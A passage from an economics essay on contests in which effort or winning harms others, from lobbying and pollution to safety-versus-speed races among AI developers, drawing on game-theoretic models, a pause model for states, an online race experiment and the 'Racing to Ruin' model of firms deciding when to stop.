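| Only the winner | 20 | 20 | 36.8 | 0 |

In a lawsuit, the loser can end up bearing part of the cost of the winner's effort. If the loser has to refund half of the winner's legal costs, each side in a lottery contest over a prize of 100 spends 50 instead of 25 and expects to gain nothing. In a patent race, a rival's spending can instead hurt the winner by making the patent less valuable, which leads contestants to spend less.

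These figures leave out any harm that a contestant's effort does to the contestant itself. If each unit of effort by either side also did 1 unit of harm to both sides, a contestant would lose 2 for every unit of its own effort, and its effort would halve to 12.5. A state therefore has a reason to build fewer weapons if they endanger its own people, but danger to a neighbouring country gives it no such reason.

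Chowdhury and Sheremeta assume that contestants take part only if they expect at least the losing prize, which limits how much the rival's effort can harm a loser. This assumption makes sense if a contestant can escape the harm by staying out, but a state that disarms may still be in danger from its rival's weapons. If each unit of the rival's effort harmed both winner and loser by 2, each state would expect a payoff of −25 from competing, but a state that disarmed alone would expect −50.

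Betto and Thomas (2021), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, study contests in which the players are unequal and effort changes the value of the winner's reward. A player who has higher costs and values the prize less sometimes does better than their opponent, which cannot happen in an ordinary all-pay auction.

### Effort at someone else's expense

Bystanders may also pay for the contestants' effort. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which entrepreneurs borrow money for research, and the loser goes bankrupt and cannot repay. Because the loser doesn't pay for its research, each of two rivals spends a third of the prize instead of a quarter. With a prize of 100, each rival's expected gain rises from 25 to 33.3, but the loser's lenders lose 33.3. The combined gain of rivals and lenders falls from 50 to 33.3. Lenders who foresaw this would charge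 more interest, which would shift some of the cost back to the entrepreneurs.

A subsidy for the winner can leave even the contestants worse off. In some competitions to supply weapons, several companies pay to develop prototypes and the government shares only the winner's costs. If two companies compete for a prize worth 100 and the government refunds half of the winner's costs, each company spends 40 instead of 25. Each expects to gain 20, less than without the subsidy, and taxpayers pay 20 for the refund. The contest might still be worthwhile if the extra spending produced better weapons.

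Effort can also change how much harm the winners are allowed to do. *The effects of rent seeking over tradable pollution permits* (Hanley and MacKenzie, 2009) considers companies that lobby a regulator for permits to pollute. Lobbying can increase the total number of permits as well as a company's share of them, and welfare usually falls as the regulator becomes more responsive to lobbying. The later version, *The Effects of Rent Seeking* (2010), notes an exception. Extra permits make each permit less valuable, so the companies may lobby less, and what they save on lobbying can outweigh the damage from the extra pollution.

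### Useful effort can still be excessive

Some of what contestants spend benefits other people. When American regulators controlled air fares and entry to routes, for example, airlines competed by offering lavish service, which passengers enjoyed. *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) mentions this case but models a narrower kind of benefit, in which everyone's effort makes the prize larger. Under the lottery rule, contestants in this model always put in too much effort, even though a rival may collect the reward for their work.

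Suppose total effort is at the level that maximizes the surplus, which is the prize minus the effort. If one contestant exerts a little more, the surplus hardly changes, but that contestant's chance of winning the prize rises. Every contestant therefore has a reason to exert more. In Chung's example, the prize is 2√E, where E is total effort. The surplus is largest when total effort is 1, which produces a prize of 2 and a surplus of 1. Two rivals exert 2.25 between them, which raises the prize to 3 but lowers the surplus to 0.75.

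The usual measure of rent dissipation would put the waste at 75%, because the rivals spend 2.25 on a prize of 3. Chung points out that this is misleading when effort helps to create the prize, and proposes measuring the share of the best possible surplus that the contest loses, which is 25% here. The contestants can also spend too little if effort only weakly affects the chance of winning, which happens in this example when the power in Tullock's formula is below 0.5.

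Chung's measure still includes only the contestants' gains and spending. If each unit of effort caused 0.5 units of harm to bystanders, two rivals would cause 1.125 units of harm, more than the whole surplus of 0.75. The best total effort would fall from 1 to 0.44, but the rivals would still spend 2.25 because neither counts this harm.

### When more rivals mean more harm

Harm that comes from winning need not grow with the number of contestants. If twenty companies compete for one licence, only one factory is built, and the villagers are no worse off than with fewer competitors if all the companies would build the same kind. But more competitors leave less surplus to offset the harm. In a lottery contest for a prize worth 100, n companies have a combined surplus of 100/n after subtracting their effort. With two companies, the contest is worse than having no factory once the harm to the villagers,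 B, exceeds 50. With ten, it is worse once B exceeds 10.

Under the lottery rule, harm that comes from effort grows with the number of contestants. If each unit of effort does 0.5 of harm to bystanders, two rivals for a prize of 100 cause 25 of harm, three cause 33, and ten cause 45. The total stays below 50 however many join. The second contestant adds the most harm, because a lone contestant could win with almost no effort. In an all-pay auction with two or more equal rivals, the expected harm is always 50, because their average total effort doesn't depend on how many compete.

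In Chung's example, adding rivals increases the harm and reduces the benefit. Ten contestants exert 3.61 units of effort and keep a surplus of only 0.19, so a harm of about 0.05 per unit of effort makes the contest a net loss. With two contestants, the harm could be up to 0.33 per unit before the contest became a net loss. Benefits to outsiders also matter more when competition is stronger. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) finds that making scientists' efforts to win research grants socially valuable brings larger gains when the contest is more competitive.

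These comparisons count only contestants who compete. Adding potential rivals may not have the same effect, because some may stay out. In *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007) let participants decide whether to enter before they choose their effort. They find that the usual rule, that rent dissipation rises with the number of potential participants, is "far from general". Where effort causes the harm, having more potential entrants therefore does not necessarily put bystanders in more danger.

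### Contestants who care about the victims

Real contestants may care about the villagers, but this concern changes effort less than one might expect. Suppose Anne and Bob both value the licence at 100, would build identical factories, and regret each unit of the villagers' loss as much as a unit of their own. The villagers lose B whoever wins, so Anne and Bob's regret is a shared loss, like the polluted river, and each still spends 25. In this contest, it is true that "if I don't build it, somebody else will". Their concern could still make them willing to sign an agreement that neither will build.

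If one factory is cleaner, concern for the villagers can make its owner compete harder. In the earlier case, Anne's factory would harm the villagers by 10 and Bob's by 80. If only Anne cares about this harm, winning spares her an extra regret of 70, so her prize spread is 170. She spends 39.6, Bob spends 23.3, and she wins 63% of the time. The villagers' average loss falls from 45 to about 36, but total effort rises from 50 to 63, which outweighs their gain.

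The outcome is worse if both contestants care about the villagers and each wrongly believes that their own factory is the clean one. Each would then spend 42.5 to protect the village from the other's factory, and the villagers would be no safer.

Customers may also punish a company that does harm. A boycott that costs the winner 40 reduces the prize spread to 60, and each company's effort falls to 15. Liability and taxes can work the same way. But if customers blame the whole industry and both companies lose 40, their effort stays at 25. A boycott would have to cost the winner at least 100 to deter the companies completely, whatever the harm to the village.

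Employees can make effort more expensive by demanding higher pay to work on a harmful project. If employees at both companies demand 25% more, each company still spends 25 but gets only 20 units of work. This helps bystanders if the work causes the harm, but not if the finished factory does. If the employees of only one company make this demand, its chance of winning falls to 44%, and the project may go to the other company.

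### Bystanders who join the contest

People who expect to suffer may resist. Hillman and Long cite several models in which the losers from a transfer, such as the customers of a would-be monopolist, oppose the rent seekers.

Suppose the villagers can act as one and enter the lottery contest as a third contestant. If they win, nobody builds the factory. The two companies spend 50 between them when the villagers do nothing, so it pays the villagers to join only if B is above 50. The results for two larger harms are:

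| Harm to the village | Villagers' effort | Total effort | Chance of no factory | Villagers' expected loss, including effort | Everyone together, without the villagers' effort | Everyone together, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33% | 88.9 | −50 | −66.7 |
| 300 | 61.2 | 85.7 | 71% | 146.9 | −250 | −142.9 |

The villagers gain by joining the contest in both cases. But when the harm is 100, it equals the factory's value to its owner, so blocking the factory produces no net benefit to offset the extra effort. When the harm is 300, the benefit of often blocking the factory is much larger than the effort spent on the fight.

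Opposition can also come from within a competing group. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Baik and Lee (2025) analyse contests between two groups whose members can help their own group win or sabotage it. For example, if a town bids to host a factory, residents who would live next to it may prefer the town to lose. For some parameter values, the model has equilibria without sabotage.

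Villagers who act separately may do nothing. If the harm of 300 is spread evenly over 300 people, each would lose 1, far below the stake of 50 above which joining the contest is worthwhile. The first unit of effort would cost a villager 1 and reduce their own expected loss by only 0.02. The rest of the benefit would go to the neighbours, so the companies would face no opposition even though the factory did three times as much harm as it was worth.

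## How the contest changes precaution against accidents

A contestant can make an accident less likely, usually by going more slowly, whereas the smoke from the factory reached the village whatever the two companies did. Speeding up raises a contestant's chance of winning, but also the risk of an accident if it does win.

### Speed against safety

A small illustrative model, not taken from the literature, shows how each kind of harm affects this choice. Two firms race to develop a technology, and each picks a speed y between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their total speed, as in a lottery contest. The winner's chance of an accident equals its speed, so a firm that wins at a speed of 0.3 has a 30% chance of an accident. Speed has no drawback apart from this risk. The loser never finishes its technology and so cannot cause an accident.

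Four amounts describe the outcomes:

- V is what the winner gets if there is no accident.
- L is what the winner loses if there is one.
- D is the harm the loser suffers from being beaten.
- H is the further harm the loser suffers if the winner has an accident.

Firm i's expected payoff against firm j is

[yᵢ((1 − yᵢ)V − yᵢL) − yⱼ(D + yⱼH)] / (yᵢ + yⱼ)

Suppose both firms are moving at speed y and one of them speeds up by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/(4y), and winning is better than losing by V − y(V + L) + D + yH. But half the time the firm would have won anyway, and then the extra speed adds ε to its risk of an accident, which would cost it V + L. It has no reason to change speed when the gain equals the cost:

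[V − y(V + L) + D + yH] / (4y) = (V + L) / 2

Solving for y gives

y = (V + D) / (3(V + L) − H)

If the result is above 1, or the denominator is zero or less, both firms choose a speed of 1. Since the winner's speed is also its accident risk, y is the probability that the race ends in an accident. With V at 100 and the other amounts at zero unless stated, the results are:

| Harm | Accident risk | Each firm expects |
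|---|---|---|
| None beyond the lost prize | 33% | 33.3 |
| Being beaten costs the loser 100 (D) | 67% | −33.3 |
| An accident costs the loser 100 (H) | 50% | 0 |
| An accident costs the winner 100 (L) | 17% | 33.3 |
| An accident costs both firms 100 (L and H) | 20% | 20 |
| An accident costs bystanders 100 | 33% | 33.3 |

In the first row, the firms take care only because an accident would destroy the prize. When both move at 33%, a firm that speeds up by one percentage point adds 0.75 points to its chance of winning. Winning is worth 66.7 on average, so this raises the firm's expected payoff by 0.5, but the extra risk of an accident lowers it by the same amount. Both firms would do better at 10%, where each would expect 45. But if one stayed at 10%, the other could speed up to 23% and expect 54.

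If being beaten harms the loser by 100, winning at a speed of 33% is worth 166.7 more than losing. The same percentage point of speed now gains a firm 1.25 and still loses it only 0.5, so both firms speed up until the risk reaches 67%. Harm to the loser raised spending in the earlier contests for the same reason, but here the firms give up safety instead of money.

The third row is the least intuitive, because a danger to the rival alone makes both firms more reckless. The damage from a firm's own accident falls on its rival, so the firm has no new reason to be careful, but it has a new reason to win, since losing would expose it to an accident by the other firm. At a speed of 33%, losing now costs a firm 33.3 on average, and an extra percentage point of speed brings in 0.75 at a cost of 0.5. The faster one firm goes, the more the other has to fear from losing. If an accident cost the loser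 200, both firms would abandon all precaution and an accident would be certain.

An accident that costs both firms 100 doesn't change the difference between winning and losing, just as the pollution of the shared river didn't. But a firm's own speed affects how likely the accident is, and the winner would now lose 200 in an accident, including the prize. An extra percentage point of speed therefore costs a firm 1 instead of 0.5, and both firms slow down to 20%. If the accident hurt only the winner, they would slow down to 17%.

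Harm to bystanders again has no effect on how much risk the firms choose, so both still run a 33% risk unless liability or some other rule makes them pay for that harm.

The model overstates the benefit of going slowly because it assumes that someone always wins and that nobody loses anything by waiting. Under those assumptions, the ideal speed for everyone is barely above zero. In reality, delaying a new medicine or source of energy would harm the people who would use it. The model is useful for comparing the rows of the table, but its percentages are not estimates for any real technology.

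### Enmity between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this kind. In the model, several teams race to build the first true AI, and the race ends when one succeeds. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

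A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is the teams' "enmity" towards one another, which measures the harm from losing as the difference between a safe victory and a safe defeat. If e is 0, the teams don't care who builds the safe AI, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

With these payoffs, the illustrative model gives an accident risk of e/(2 + e). The risk is 33% when enmity is 1, 20% when it is 0.5, and zero when the teams don't care who wins. The first row of the table above has an enmity of 1, since a firm gets nothing if it is beaten or if there is an accident.

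In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk also depends on µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is high, the teams differ so much in ability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than a defeat. The cost is ε/n, because it would have won one time in n anyway. Balancing the two gives

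s = µ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Lower enmity, fewer teams and a greater role for capability all make this risk smaller.

### What the teams know

More information changes the results. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on precautions, while strong teams can be careful. The most capable team always wins, so a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak.

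If every team's capability is public, how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the lead. That is not worth doing if the leader's safety level is at most the lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With no lead, it would take no precautions.

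The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing. Making everything public is usually more dangerous than letting each team know only about itself, but it is safer in the fourth row, where capability and enmity are both low.

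Armstrong and colleagues draw only cautious advice from this. Keeping capabilities secret may make a race safer, but they point out that it can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement. They also thought total ignorance was fairly realistic at the time, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Total ignorance is less realistic for companies that already sell advanced AI systems and can try one another's products.

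### Does a larger field make a race more dangerous?

In this model, adding teams increases the risk both when no team's capability is known and when every team's is. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, as the last two rows show, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that an industry split among more firms is more dangerous. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so AGI is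 more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

A year earlier, one of the three, Polborn (2025), had found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where the race is most reckless with two rivals and becomes less so as more join. In the model, each player develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for all the players. The risk depends on the least restricted version.

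Polborn's historical example is the fear during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, said he would stop the work if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn dismisses the idea that anyone could have known the probability so exactly. The model could also apply to gangs fighting over a city, if too much violence would bring a police crackdown on all of them.

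The two views can be compared by extending the illustrative model to n firms. If an accident costs every firm 100, the risk becomes 100(n − 1)/(200(2n − 1) − 100(n − 1)). For Polborn's model, the figures below assume that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, that the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and that a small advantage is nearly decisive (a power of 30 in Tullock's formula):

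| Firms | Illustrative model | Polborn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 39% |
| 10 | 31% | 21% |

The models give different results because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause harm. In both, a little extra speed is less likely to change who wins when there are many rivals. Going from two firms to ten cuts this benefit by 64%. In the illustrative model, a firm's own recklessness can cause an accident only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls by 80%, from one half to one tenth. The risk from extra speed therefore falls by more than the benefit, so firms go faster. In Polborn's model, a firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's endangers itself even if it loses. That risk hardly changes as rivals join.

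Polborn makes the same distinction when comparing the model with that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the first success stops all other work. That assumption suits a technology that gives the first developer lasting control, whereas Polborn's suits an industry where several firms have dangerous products at the same time. Some AI companies could fit Polborn's assumption now and the other one later, so neither result shows whether merging two of them would make the race safer.

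Polborn's result holds if no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe, and it describes only the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if one rival has dropped every restriction, the others gain no safety by keeping theirs and only make themselves less likely to win. For the same reason, all players are equally reckless in any equilibrium where they don't randomise. The player that most wants to win determines that level of recklessness, so a cautious company cannot make the race safer by setting a good example.

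The models agree more closely about the effect of a more decisive lead, which usually increases the risk. In Polborn's example with two players, raising the power from 3 to 30 increases the risk from 7% to 42%. In the first row of the illustrative model, raising the power from 1 to 2 increases the risk from 33% to 50%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races for dangerous military technology are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive.

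### Racing for something not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms cut safety so far that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. The firms keep racing anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

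The illustrative model can produce the same situation. Suppose that an accident costs both firms 100 and that being beaten costs the loser 200. Both then run a 60% risk of an accident. Winning is worth −20 on average, because the winner gets 100 40% of the time and loses 100 otherwise. Losing is worth −260, so each firm would rather win than lose, though both would prefer that the race had never started.

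Some leaders of AI companies warn that the technology could be catastrophic while investing billions in it. The model shows that a firm could sincerely give such warnings, invest without expecting a good result, and sincerely support rules that slowed everyone down, all at the same time. It can't show which companies hold these attitudes.

More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

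According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to going more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can gain. In the first row of the illustrative model, if one firm committed to a speed of 28%, its rival would slow from 33% to 32%. The committed firm's expected payoff would rise from 33.3 to 33.7, and its rival's to 36.2. The committed firm gains so little that it might prefer to wait for the other to commit. Polborn's earlier model offers less scope for such gains, because a player that is cautious alone only gives up part of its chance of winning.

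### When a pause is in a state's interest

These models all let firms or teams choose from a range of speeds, but governments may face a cruder choice between racing and stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that choice for two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically important mental work. The paper shows that a state's better choice depends on how bad a disaster would be, whereas critics of a moratorium argue that each state would do better to continue whatever the other did.

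If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of such a disaster, and a winner that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. In this model a disaster can be far worse than a rival's victory, which Armstrong and colleagues did not allow in theirs.

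Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and luck plays a fairly small part in who wins. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, but 15% of those victories end in disaster, so its expected payoff is about 0.69 − 0.12C. If C is above 1.6, a state does better to pause as long as its rival does.

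It takes a much larger C to make a state pause while its rival races. If both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, but the other state will probably win and may cause the disaster anyway. Pausing alone lowers the risk of disaster only from 15% to about 12%, which is worth the lost chance of winning only if C is above 8.9. The two thresholds vary with the assumptions. In the table, σ measures how uncertain the race is:

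| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause is stable if C is above | A joint race stops being stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold the states always race, and above the higher one they always pause. Between the two, a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, because each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it doesn't.

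When one state is well ahead, the weaker state can be more dangerous than the leader. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and can do so safely. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is above 3.9.

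When both states "pause" in the equations, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe, so the result supports careful development more directly than a ban on building superintelligence. Because one state always wins, σ works like the role of luck in a contest, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A higher σ makes a joint pause easier to sustain because racing does less to determine the winner.

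Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. The states choose only once, between two options, they agree on how bad a disaster would be, and the race ends with the first success. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, they expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states, but Polborn's result shows that this depends on whether the losers' technology is also dangerous. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. None of this evidence measures C on the model's scale, so it can't show which side of a threshold any government is on.

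The size of W is also in dispute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to take over the world, while others think espionage would soon erase its lead. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. If they are right and China would hold back as long as the United States did, the lower threshold applies to an American government deciding whether to pause.

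### An experiment with a race

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online to play companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

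The player who had gone furthest received 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 units per round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

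Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The planned comparison between the 60% and 90% groups found no significant difference. Participants' earlier choices among gambles did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

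People took these risks even when they stood to lose a lot. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. Part of the reason may be that a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would beat a rival who never did, with only a 10% risk of a setback.

The higher rate in the 10% group is harder to interpret. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the 10% group and the others was no longer significant.

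The more striking findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not specified in advance. In the strongest, based on one regression, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the illustrative model, where a firm's best speed rises with its rival's. It does not establish that one choice caused the other, since both depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

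The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than one who was ahead. The difference was barely significant when the analysis accounted for players' first choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.11). In a simpler regression that treated all situations alike, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

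The experiment also involved only private risk. A setback made the winner lose everything but did not affect the loser, so falling behind protected a player. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, among four simple strategies, the only equilibrium in the 90% group was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against a reckless rival, this left a player half a step behind and out of danger. Falling behind offers no such protection in a race where a disaster would harm everyone.

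The results therefore can't show how people respond when their accidents would harm others. Testing that would require some pairs to play a version in which the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's savings. If people behave as the illustrative model implies, those pairs would choose Unsafe more often, because losing would carry an added risk for each player and winning would not.

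## When disaster would ruin the winner too

Rivals seem to have a strong reason for restraint when a disaster would ruin the winner along with everyone else. No firm gains by winning a market that is about to vanish, so each should slow down before the danger becomes serious, without outside intervention. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals can restrain one another when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome.

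The heads of two leading AI companies have expressed that interest. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Hashim concluded in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* that only governments working together could restrain the companies.

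In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with the Davos remarks and ask why coordination is hard. In their model, firms watch each other and decide at every moment whether to continue, unlike in the models where firms choose their precautions once and cannot respond to their rivals.

### When another step is no longer worth the risk

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed. Each firm decides when to stop and cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens if it hasn't already, depends only on the more advanced firm's level of technology.

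Only developing the technology risks disaster, so once both firms stop, they are safe and keep earning from what they have built. It is as if some unknown level of technology would trigger the disaster, and each step forward might reach that level.

Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. Another month of work would raise its profits permanently by some percentage, but might also destroy them. The firm should stop once

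proportional gain in profit from moving ahead ≤ hazard rate

If a month's work would raise profits by 2%, the firm would continue at a 1% risk of disaster but stop at a 3% risk. The size of the firm's profits doesn't matter, because a richer firm has proportionately more to gain and to lose. Patience doesn't matter either, since both the gain and the loss would be permanent.

### How far the race goes

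While both firms are active, each wants to know whether the other will also stop if it does. Fudenberg and Koh find the answer by imagining a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. This firm expects each step to put it ahead, but its rival keeps pace. It therefore overestimates its gain, and stops only when even the overestimate no longer exceeds the hazard rate.

If the firms observe each other perfectly, they never go beyond that point in equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Continuing would be worse than stopping even if the rival stayed where it was, which it might not. Before that point, however, a firm that stopped would fall behind its rival, so both may continue even though both would gain from stopping together.

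The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress is at least as valuable, in percentage terms, when its rival is more advanced. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never advanced.

One of their cases has two firms that make the same product and reduce its cost through research. With the values they use, the price is 5 minus total output (in suitable units), the cost per unit starts at 1, and t units of progress reduce it to e⁻ᵗ. The hazard rate is constant at 0.5. If both firms have a cost of c, moving ahead raises a firm's profit at the rate

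4c / (5 − c)

This rate is 1 at the start, twice the hazard rate of 0.5, so neither firm wants to stop first. It falls to 0.5 when the cost reaches 0.556, after 0.588 units of progress. For a firm whose rival still has a cost of 1, the rate is 4c/(6 − 2c), which falls to 0.5 at a cost of 0.6, after 0.511 units. The leader must therefore stop at a cost between 0.556 and 0.6.

If the two firms could decide jointly, they would never start. When both advance, each firm's profit grows half as fast as it would if that firm advanced alone, because each firm's progress hurts the other. This growth rate equals the hazard rate at the start and falls below it afterwards. By the time the firms reach the upper bound, each firm's profit has risen by 23%, but the chance of having lost everything is 25%.

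Another of their cases is closer to a contest. The firms compete for shares of a growing market, and a lead of one unit gives a firm 73% of the sales. The value of the market grows at a rate of 0.3 with a firm's own progress. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Their formulas give these results for the two cases:

| | Best for the two firms together | Lower bound | Upper bound |
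|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting costs: technology level reached | 0 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Cutting costs: chance of disaster | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Market shares: technology level reached | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 |
| Market shares: chance of disaster | 22% | 44% | 78% |

Fear of common ruin eventually stops the firms in both cases. But in the market-share case, they may stop only after running a 78% chance of disaster, because each firm keeps racing for the chance to take customers from its rival long after the growth of the market no longer justifies the risk.

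Firms have even less reason to hold back if the danger persists after development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology whose permanent background risk depends on the highest level any firm has reached. Stopping then only keeps the risk from rising further, so firms have no reason to stop if the risk doesn't grow with the technology, however severe it is. More background risk can even prolong the race, because firms that will probably be ruined anyway have less to protect.

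### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate is 1, so a race that continues lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. The discount rate is 0.1. Measured against current profits per unit of time, a firm's payoffs are:

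- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does

With perfect observation, both firms stop immediately in every equilibrium. If news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. Each firm expects the other to continue for so long that it would lose more by stopping first than it would be likely to save.

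A delay of 15 units is very long for a race that would normally end in disaster after one. The news still has a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster, and survival is worth so much more than racing that this small chance nearly justifies stopping. The firms would need faster news if progress were more profitable or if they were less patient. They could cooperate with slower news if the hazard rate were higher or if falling behind did more harm, because both make an endless race less attractive.

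Even with faster news, each firm has a reason to delay. It would like to stop second, since it can gain a little ground before it learns that the other has stopped. But that gain shrinks as news speeds up, while every moment of joint delay still exposes both firms to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the perfect-observation limit shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to the average delay in news.

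### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will stop when stopping makes sense. Suppose instead that the rival may be a firm that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but a firm that didn't believe in the danger would act the same way. Trust is the chance that the rival is willing to stop.

A firm can stop first and hope that a willing rival hears about it in time. Alternatively, both can stop at the same moment because each expects the other to do so, without waiting for proof. Whether either method works depends on trust:

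- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, willing firms may both stop immediately, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium because neither would stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay, which limits how likely two willing firms are to race for ever.

With the same values as before, the boundaries are:

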